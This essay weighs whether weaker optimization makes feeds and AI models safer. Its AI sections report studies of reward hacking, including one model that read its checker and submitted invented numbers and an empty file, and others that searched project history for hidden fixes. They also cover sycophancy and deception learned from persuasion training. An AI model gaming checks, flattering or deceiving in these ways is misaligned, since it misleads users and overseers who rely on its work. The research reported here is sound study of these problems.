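An experiment can also overstate the benefit of dropping ranking, because a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts the most. Of every 100 posts written under ranking, 20 are provocative. If the accounts behind those 20 double their output once all feeds are chronological, and no one else changes, 40 of 120 posts are provocative, or 33 percent. The platform-wide reduction is then 7 points, about a third of what the experiment found. If those accounts post more than about 2.7 times as much as before, provocative posts make up a larger share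 of what people see than they did with ranking.

| Who has a chronological feed | Provocative share of posts written | Seen on a ranked feed | Seen on a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few users in an experiment | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone, and provocation no longer pays | 10% | – | 10% |
| Everyone, and provocative accounts post twice as much | 33% | – | 33% |

The experiment compares two numbers in the top row. A decision about the whole platform depends on a comparison between rows. Let *E(f, c)* be what a person sees on feed *f*, either ranked (*R*) or chronological (*C*), when a share *c* of all users have chronological feeds. Then

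$$\underbrace{E(C,1)-E(R,0)}_{\text{platform-wide change}} = \underbrace{E(C,0)-E(R,0)}_{\text{experiment}} + \underbrace{E(C,1)-E(C,0)}_{\text{spillover}}$$

This is −30 = −20 − 10 in the first case and −7 = −20 + 13 in the second. Recruiting more participants makes the experimental term more precise, but it doesn't help measure the spillover as long as *c* stays close to zero.

Friends' reshares add another spillover, because people can only reshare what they have seen. Suppose that reshares make up a quarter of a chronological feed, and that friends with ranked feeds, where 40 percent of posts are provocative, reshare such posts in proportion to what they see. A participant in the experiment then sees 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 percent provocative posts, not 20. The experiment measures a reduction of 15 points, half of the 30 that would follow if everyone switched and provocative posts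 no longer brought their authors extra attention.

### How ranking could change what people write

In a November 2026 commentary, Clementson describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. In this account, ranking gives some messages more reach than others, people who post learn "what travels", and the supply of messages gradually shifts for everyone, including those who never use a ranked feed. If so, a ranked feed could seriously damage public debate even though researchers who switch it off for individual users find little change in those users' attitudes. Clementson offers this as a way to reconcile the existing findings but does not measure the shift.

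Commenting on the 2020 Meta studies, the political scientist Kevin Munger argued that social media's largest effect by far is the way audience feedback affects the people who produce content. Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, writes that the large exposure studies "measured the wrong thing". On this view, platforms have changed politics mainly by making politicians, journalists and movements compete for attention, which they can win most efficiently with threats, enemies and broken taboos. If outrageous politicians are the ones people hear, politics can become more outrageous without anyone ordering it.

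Some of the experiments recorded what participants posted, with mixed results, but they could only show whether people imitate what they read. The participants' followers still had ordinary feeds, so a participant who wrote something provocative could expect the same reach as before. None of the experiments tested what happens when that reach disappears.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) argues that a platform's routine experiments have trouble testing how producers respond to an algorithm change, because the platform cannot easily put producers into separate groups and producers often take time to adapt. The paper uses game theory instead. In its "exposure game", producers compete for a fixed amount of user attention by choosing what to make, and the algorithm divides the attention among them. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, where no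 producer could gain by changing their content while the others keep theirs the same, and treat the content in it as what the algorithm encourages.

According to the paper, producers respond to exploration, which is how far an algorithm spreads exposure beyond the content it predicts will suit a user best. High exploration encourages them to make broadly appealing content, while low exploration leads them to specialize. Making a feed more random would therefore also change what is worth producing. The result assumes that producers care only about exposure and know how to get it, which probably describes a professional publisher better than someone posting holiday photos.

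Ranking also lets a platform reward creators with exposure. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models this reward as an incentive for creators to put in effort. When the platform in the model can also pay creators, it relies less on exposure and makes fewer recommendations that viewers would rather not see. A platform that dropped ranking could no longer direct exposure to the creators it wanted to keep. It might pay them instead, or lose some of them, and the average quality of posts could fall for reasons unrelated to provocation.

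Ranking also lets users influence each other. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a feedback loop in which users' clicks and shares affect how visible a post is to later users, whose reactions then affect its visibility again. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. An experiment that moves a few people to a chronological feed leaves this loop running for everyone else, whereas dropping ranking across the whole platform would stop it.

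Given these arguments, people would probably write differently on an unranked platform, but it is unclear whether the result would be better. Clementson and Törnberg focus on how ranking rewards provocation, but a chronological feed would reward frequent posting instead.

### A counterfactual model of Italian Twitter

Pisani and colleagues estimated how a chronological feed for everyone would have changed public debate on Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. They had records of which posts by politicians and news outlets other users retweeted. They kept only consistently active accounts, which left 75 to 90 of these prominent accounts and about 7,400 to 9,400 users in each month's data.

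The model separates what people see from how they react. For each user and each prominent account, it multiplies three quantities to get an expected number of retweets:

- the number of posts the user sees in a month, estimated from how much they retweeted the month before
- the share of those posts that come from the account, which depends on how often the account posts and on how much similar users retweet it
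- the probability that the user retweets a post from that account after seeing it, estimated from how often they did so the month before

The researchers observed only the posts and retweets. They had no record of what anyone saw, so they chose the model's settings to reproduce each month's retweets as closely as possible. To simulate a chronological feed, they left the first and third quantities alone and replaced the second with

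$$q_{ul} = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{j \in F_u} A_j}$$

where *A* is the number of posts an account published that month and *F* is the set of accounts the user had retweeted the month before, which stands in for the accounts they follow. For example, someone who had retweeted a newspaper that posts 300 times a month and a politician who posts 100 times would get 75 percent of their posts from the newspaper.

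The model fits the real data reasonably well. In 54 of 55 months, it described users' retweets better than the assumption that they would repeat the previous month's behavior. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. The model's monthly estimates correlated strongly with the real values for average retweets (0.86) and for how widely people spread their attention (0.85), and less strongly for how segregated audiences were (0.61).

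The next table shows the simulated effects of a chronological feed and of an adjusted ranking that the researchers designed. The adjusted ranking gives less advantage to accounts that post a lot and more weight to what dissimilar users retweet. Attention diversity is the share of the prominent accounts that a user effectively divides their retweets among. Segregation measures how far the accounts fall into groups with separate audiences.

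| Change for all users | Chronological feed | Adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets per user per month | −1.5 | +3.8 |
| Attention diversity | +0.012 | +0.001 |
| Segregation | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Retweets fell on average, but in about a third of the simulations people retweeted more with a chronological feed than with the ranked one. This proportion hardly changed with the number of users switched. Pisani and colleagues infer that whether retweets rise or fall depends on the month. Users in the data averaged between 11 and 52 retweets a month, so a loss of 1.5 is between 3 and 13 percent.

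The diversity figure is based on the effective number of accounts a user retweets. For a user who splits their retweets equally among four accounts, that number is four. If one account gets 70 percent and the other three get 10 percent each, the effective number falls to 1 / (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9. With 75 to 90 accounts in the data, a gain of 0.012 in the diversity figure amounts to about one more account per user. The researchers think the true gain could be larger, because differences between months were only about half as large in the model as in reality.

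The chronological feed improved diversity and reduced segregation about ten times as much as the adjusted ranking did. This counts in favor of removing ranking rather than redirecting it, at least for someone who cares more about these two outcomes than about hostility, which the model does not include. However, the researchers chose the adjustments as an illustration and did not search for the best ones.

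Some of the gain also follows directly from how a chronological feed is defined in the simulation. The ranked feed favors the accounts that a user and similar people already retweet most. The chronological feed ignores how often the user retweeted each account, so attention almost has to spread out.

The model also leaves out the spillovers that make a platform-wide change different from an experiment. It takes the prominent accounts' posts from the real data, so those accounts write what they wrote under ranking. In the earlier example, provocative posts would stay at 20 percent of what people write. Each simulation stops after one month, and users do not affect each other within that month. Segregation is a property of the whole network, but in this model it changes only because many people's feeds change separately.

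The model also doesn't account for people spending less time on Twitter without ranking, as Facebook and Instagram users did when their feeds were unranked. If Twitter users saw fewer posts, they would presumably retweet less than they do in the simulation.

### Simulated users who build a network

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates a platform where users can affect each other. The researchers created 500 artificial users, based each one's profile on a respondent to a survey of American voters, and used the language model GPT-4o-mini to choose their actions. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. The follower network grew out of the simulated users' choices and wasn't copied from real people.

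Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. The basic version showed strangers' posts that had attracted many reposts, while the chronological version showed the most recent posts from strangers. The change applied only to strangers' posts. Unlike this version, the chronological feeds in the experiments on Facebook and X removed most strangers' posts.

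Chronological order made attention much more equal. Larooij and Törnberg measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of them. The coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The most followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, although the average user still had about seven. This happened because a chronological feed shows recent posts whether or not they are popular, so early popularity no longer brings more popularity.

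But chronological order strengthened the link between extremity and influence. In the basic version, more partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and got slightly more reposts (0.09), and both correlations rose when the feed became chronological. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. If this happened on a real platform, the most popular accounts would lose influence, but the most extreme ones would gain influence relative to moderates.

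The result about equality is more convincing than the one about extremity because its mechanism is simple and the change is large. The correlations with extremity were weak to begin with, and the correlation between extremity and followers ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across five runs of the same basic version. Evidence from real users is mixed. Twitter's ranking generally amplified extreme parties less than moderate ones, which fits the simulation, but it also showed American users more hostility.

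Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems of social media may lie less in the algorithm than in how networks grow through reposting. They write that echo chambers, unequal attention and the prominence of extreme users all appeared without recommendation algorithms. That overstates the result from the basic version, where half of every feed was posts selected for their popularity. The chronological version is better evidence for the claim, because users there still overwhelmingly followed people from their own party.

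They also tested a feed that promoted posts expressing empathy and reasoning. Of the six changes, only this one substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It also slightly increased following across party lines, but it made attention somewhat more unequal. As in the Italian model, no change greatly improved every outcome.

People simulated by language models are a weak substitute for real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that the models give less varied answers than humans and can give different answers when researchers repeat a test. In the paper's own simulation of 13,835 users, moving two news posts to the top of a 40-post feed raised engagement with news about sevenfold compared with placing the same number at random. Real people also pay more attention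 to the top of a feed, but these simulated users read all 40 posts at once, so part of the effect may come from how a language model handles a long prompt. The same problem could affect any simulation that compares ways of ordering posts.

Li and colleagues checked one of their treatments, adding news to feeds, against an experiment on humans and found effects in the same direction. Nobody can do this for a platform-wide chronological feed, because there is no human experiment to compare it with. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the basic version of their simulation with two other language models and got similar patterns, but their chronological results come from GPT-4o-mini alone. Their simulated users also write about the news without trying to gain followers, so the simulation does not test whether people would stop being provocative if it no longer gained them followers.

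### Twitter's move to ranking in 2016

Platforms that have changed their feeds for everyone have usually added ranking. Twitter did so in early 2016, after a decade of mostly chronological feeds. Slate's *Twitter's New Order* (2017) reports the company's claim that people spent more time reading, liking and retweeting as a result. They also wrote more tweets, which surprised Twitter's product managers. "Every possible engagement and attention metric went up", said Deepak Rao, who managed the feed, though Twitter would not say by how much.

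If ranking led people to write more, dropping it for everyone might lead them to write less, leaving less to read, and use could fall further than in an experiment. On Facebook, people given unranked feeds spent 21 percent less time there while their friends still had ranked ones. Suppose that each 10 percent fall in friends' activity reduces a person's own use by a further 3 percent, an invented figure because nobody has measured the real one. If everyone lost ranking, use would then fall by 21 / (1 − 0.3), or 30 percent.

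Twitter's account is weak evidence, partly because the company had an interest in calling the change a success. Twitter kept a small random group of users on the old feed. If Rao was comparing other users with that group, the result is another experiment on individuals. If he was comparing 2016 with 2015, the result also reflects everything else that happened in a US election year. Twitter was also changing its algorithm "on an almost daily to weekly basis", as Rao put it, so there was no single change to evaluate. At first, the company ranked only a handful of tweets at the top of the feed and left the rest in chronological order, so the effect of full ranking could have been larger.

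*Polarflation* (Caveen, 2021), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, used the same change to study all 22.6 million tweets that 1,228 politically engaged British users posted over ten years. Caveen trained a classifier to recognize uncivil tweets and estimated that incivility rose by 42 percent when Twitter introduced ranking. The retweets that Caveen considered most likely to reflect the algorithm's influence were 5 to 11 percentage points more uncivil than other tweets.

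This is the most direct evidence that ranking changes what people post, and an increase of that size would matter. But everyone in the sample was on Twitter when ranking arrived, so no comparison group shows how their tweets would have changed without it. Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, only months after the change, and the vote could also have made politically engaged British users less civil. Comparing kinds of tweets helps only a little, because people may retweet angrier things than they write, whatever feed they have. The dissertation therefore shows that incivility rose around the time ranking arrived, but it cannot separate the effect of ranking from that of Brexit.

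Another case is Meta's emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election, which applied to everyone. Bagchi and colleagues measured a fall in views of untrustworthy outlets. That fall includes any response by publishers, which an experiment on individuals would leave out, but it may also reflect the election itself. Meta kept ranking posts throughout, so the case provides tentative evidence about changing a ranking for everyone, but not about removing it.

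Australia's planned rules on feed choice may eventually provide better evidence, but probably not about a platform without ranking. Slate reported that fewer than 2 percent of Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed in its first year. If the share of provocative posts in the earlier example fell in proportion to the number of people leaving ranked feeds, a 2 percent opt-out rate would lower it only from 20 to 19.8 percent. Australia intends to prompt every user to choose, which should lead more people to switch. But even if half of Australians switched, many of the accounts they follow would still be run from abroad for audiences with ranked feeds.

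## Whether AI models become safer when they are optimized less

Researchers working with language models have varied the strength of optimization while keeping the target the same, which the feed experiments did not do. In several of their experiments, moderate optimization worked better than none or a great deal, and the effect of optimizing harder depended on the target. Models trained to win over an audience mostly became more deceptive, but models that had not yet had safety training were far more likely to help with harmful requests.

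### Too little optimization and too much

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. They then usually train the model on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The reward model scores answers by predicted preference, roughly as an engagement model scores posts by predicted engagement.

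A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers to the same question, and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising *n* strengthens the optimization without changing its target.

A reward model's scores only approximate what people want, so the highest-scoring answer may not be the best one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, measured how optimizing for such scores affects quality. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models for the smaller models' scores. Those scores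 kept rising, but true quality, as measured by the larger model, rose only at first and then fell.

For best-of-*n* selection, the change in true quality closely followed the formula

$$R = d(a - bd), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d*, the square root of the divergence from the starting model, measures how much selection has changed the mix of answers. The constant *a* is how fast quality improves at first, and *b* is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

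The next table works through the formula with invented constants, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks when the software picks the best of about 147 answers. With 24 million answers, the gain is gone, and beyond that the chosen answer is worse than one picked at random. A developer who overshoots to 1,000 answers loses only 5 percent of the gain, because the curve is quite flat around its peak, but one who avoids optimization altogether gets none of the gain.

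The fall probably happens because the reward model was trained on ordinary answers and is unreliable on unusual ones. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

This experiment supports the intuition that too much optimization is harmful, but it does not support removing optimization entirely. It measured general quality rather than safety. Its starting models had already learned from human demonstrations, so "no optimization" in the table describes models that developers had already improved considerably.

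Later research has mostly refined the result. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics problems, and reduced the fall by lowering the scores of answers that were unusual for the reward model. Theoretical work suggests the fall is avoidable. In the simplified model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), choosing from more answers always helps if the reward is close enough to the truth. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) concludes that accuracy can keep improving if correct answers outnumber wrong ones among those with the very highest scores.

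How far a model can safely be optimized also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the safe amount of divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. But the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of that logarithm. If the two are proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by about 40 percent.

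These results suggest that the better a developer's reward model is, the more the developer can optimize against it. Even with a poor reward model, optimizing less does not make the AI model safer while more optimization is still improving it.

### Models trained to win an audience

The closest AI counterpart to engagement ranking is an experiment by El and Zou (2025) in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

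Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other harms. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. However, those two figures come from different training methods, and the corresponding figures for elections come from different models. The table below shows both gains and harms for each model, all from training with text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model's message won 55 percent of comparisons with the original model's.

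| Task | Model | Gain in audience (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. Populist rhetoric in campaign messages rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama, and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media also increased. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

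Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items per task. If Qwen wrote one message per item, its deceptive sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Its increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's posts became less deceptive while gaining audience, so winning people over does not always require misleading them.

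Simulated people may also have different tastes from real ones. El and Zou checked this only for Llama's sales pitches, where human participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). This supports the finding that training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show whether people preferred them because of deception.

On this evidence, the less optimized model was usually more honest. But El and Zou did not train another model just as heavily for accuracy, so they cannot tell how much of the harm came from heavy training itself and how much from its target. Safety training helps answer that question because it also optimizes models heavily, but for a different target.

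### Models before and after safety training

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Every version received two standard sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer gave real help. The table shows the share that did.

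| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct version, after training on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct version, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think version, after training on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think version, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Base model plus reinforcement learning on mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Base model plus general reinforcement learning | 55.7% | Above 35.4% |

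The base model, which has been optimized least towards human wishes, helped with harmful requests ten times as often on SORRY-Bench as the finished Instruct version. Developers have to train a model to refuse. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and ordinary pretraining doesn't teach it to treat a request for a weapon differently from a request for a recipe. Safety training is therefore a protective part of the optimization, as demotions are in a ranked feed, and a model without that optimization lacks the protection.

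The lower rows show that more training does not guarantee more safety, and no simple rule about the amount of training fits the results. The developers made the last two versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping the stage of example answers. General reinforcement learning raised the rate on SORRY-Bench to 55.7 percent, while reinforcement learning aimed at following instructions lowered it to 10.3 percent. Even the Instruct version was safest on both tests before the end of training. The versions differ in their data as well as their targets, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the differences to any one cause.

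Training a model for a harmless purpose can also undo some of the protection. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model further on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The longer they trained it, the more harmful requests it fulfilled. The average toxicity of its answers to those requests changed much less, though a polite answer can still be dangerous.

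Like an unranked feed, a base model is not a neutral baseline, because its behavior depends on its developers' choices. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, rewrote some of it to explain the dangers, and added examples of refusals. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these changes cut the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 38.8 to 8.4 percent.

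### Flattery

The AI models people use are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users or praise them when they are wrong. People often blame this on training for approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 widely available models endorsed 47 percent of the problematic actions that users described. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) summarizes other studies, which found that models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did and dropped their own answer for the user's in 58 percent of cases. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of excessive flattery.

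Whether stronger optimization increases flattery depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30 percent of its answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring of four answers. If the reward model always scores agreement higher, the returned answer will agree unless all four correct the user, so the rate of agreement rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The same amount of optimization lowers the rate to 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent, if the reward model always scores correction higher.

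Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this and tested it. They took factual questions in which the user states a false belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Under best-of-*n* selection, sycophancy increased with *n* on those questions and decreased on the others.

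This is the clearest evidence in the AI literature that stronger optimization amplifies whatever its target favors. The reward favored correcting users on most questions, yet the model flattered users more overall after reinforcement learning than before it. One possible reason, which the theory allows for, is that strong optimization selects for the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can matter more than the average score.

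Reverting to a model from before this training would not remove flattery either. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 versions of 30 open models, saved at different points in training. In a typical test, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict ("wrong"), and the user replies that the action was acceptable. They compare how often the model abandons the verdict after this reply and after a neutral remark.

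In most of the 30 models, the tendency to reverse a verdict when the user disagreed was present before any training on human approval. In the base version of OLMo 3, for example, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 54 percentage points. Later training typically changed this effect by about 11 points, upwards in some models and downwards in others. OLMo 3's Instruct version gave way less than the base model, while its Think version gave way more. The test counts every reversal, including those that correct a wrong verdict, so it does not measure how often a model ends up wrong.

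Huang and Cai also found that models with similar average rates of reversal give way on different questions. Knowing where the base model gave way usually did little to predict where the finished model would, even when the two gave way about equally often. A developer who goes back to an earlier version may therefore get about as much flattery as before, but on questions where nobody has tested for it.

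### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multistep jobs, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, in a setting where they could take shortcuts. One model, told to train and evaluate a small prediction system, read the script that would check its work and found that it only looked for certain numbers and a file. The model then submitted invented numbers and an empty file.

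Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same pretraining and size. The developers trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from the base model. V3 took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs (95 percent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was similar in all four kinds of task.

This is the strongest result in favor of less optimization, at least optimization for getting tasks done. But the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, not just in the amount of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, therefore calls the comparison suggestive evidence about one family of models. Thaman's other results also count against a general rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose developer also uses reinforcement learning, completed 86 and 88 percent of the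 standard tasks and took no shortcuts on them. OpenAI's o3 also completed 88 percent but took shortcuts in 11.8 percent of runs.

The rates rose for every model when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. R1-Zero's went from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, Sonnet's from 0 to 1.8 and Opus's from 0 to 1.2, though the last two increases could be due to chance. An earlier benchmark, *EvilGenie* (2025), found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.

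Newer results make that worry more serious. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested recent coding models, though not OpenAI's, on difficult programming problems after closing off the easy ways to cheat. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some searched the whole file system for hidden tests. The researchers suspect that the models learned this during training, in settings where they could find the answer and were rewarded for doing so. If they are right, the cause is a badly measured target, and training the model for less time in the same settings would weaken the habit but not remove it.

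Better measurement can reduce cheating without weakening the model. When Thaman protected the checking scripts and removed access to files that gave away answers, shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). Part of that fall must be because models had fewer chances to cheat, and they may well try again elsewhere. Across the 21 games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

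### Smaller and less capable models

Developers may optimize a small model just as hard as a large one. Latif and colleagues compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model, each with and without a mode in which it reasons in writing before answering. The table shows how often each size gave real help with harmful requests in each mode.

| Size (parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
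| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Turning reasoning off makes a model less capable at hard problems, and it lowered the rate of helping with harmful requests at every model size, though not significantly for the largest. Choosing a smaller model also reduces capability, but the smallest model helped with harmful requests more than twice as often as the largest. The comparison between sizes is less controlled than the one between modes, because the researchers ran the two larger models in compressed form and the developers may have trained each size differently. Harmful help from a very small model may also be less useful to the person asking.

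Smaller models tend to show less reward hacking. In Thaman's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash took shortcuts in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 4.6 percent for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3-mini did so in 7.1 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for o3. Thaman attributes such gaps mainly to heavier reinforcement learning in the models built for reasoning, and the two DeepSeek models differ greatly despite being the same size. Larger models also tend to flatter more, according to earlier studies that Shapira and colleagues cite.

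The effect of model size on overoptimization is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger model started out better and gained less, but it did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. But they found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight newer reward models from several developers, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of trick.

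Task difficulty complicates the argument for using smaller models to reduce reward hacking. Thaman gave every model the same tasks, and all of them cheated at least as much when honest work became harder. Work that is routine for a strong model may be hard for a weak one, so a weak model that takes it over could face more situations in which models cheat. Its low rate of cheating on easier tasks would then be a poor guide to its behavior in the new role.

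## Weaker and earlier AI models as fallbacks

AI companies already use weaker and earlier models as fallbacks, mostly for single requests. When a filter flags a question about hacking or dangerous biology, for example, Anthropic passes it from its newest models to an older one. This protects against misuse that requires more skill than the older model has. It protects much less against failures that require no skill, such as flattery. The older model may also be easier to trick into breaking its rules.

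### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April. On 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

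OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers illustrate how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings have 20 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

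OpenAI's rollback to an earlier GPT-4o, often the first example people think of when they argue for falling back to an earlier model, removed the behavior within days. But the earlier version had been through the same kind of training with a different mix of rewards, and it was neither weak nor lightly optimized. The case is therefore better evidence for changing a model's target than for reducing its capability or optimization.

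OpenAI also knew less about the earlier version than the word "rollback" suggests. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, so the earlier version had never passed one. OpenAI knew about that version mainly from its public use. A small trial had found that users liked the update, and the company released it even though some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

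In 2025, Anthropic put filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters sometimes blocked harmless messages. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, users could then continue the chat with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures and may be able to help". Anthropic also advised developers to retry blocked requests on Sonnet 4 automatically.

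Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels, with stricter protections for more capable ones. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that when the company released the Claude 4 models, it put Opus 4 on level 3 as a precaution and left Sonnet 4 on level 2. A blocked request could therefore go to a model with lighter protections, which is reasonable only if the weaker model could not give much dangerous help.

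OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for hacking-related requests in February 2026, with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as if it were. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the model refuses clearly malicious requests, while a separate classifier checks ambiguous ones. Those that look risky go to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the user is notified. Security professionals could get fuller access by verifying their identity, under a program announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*.

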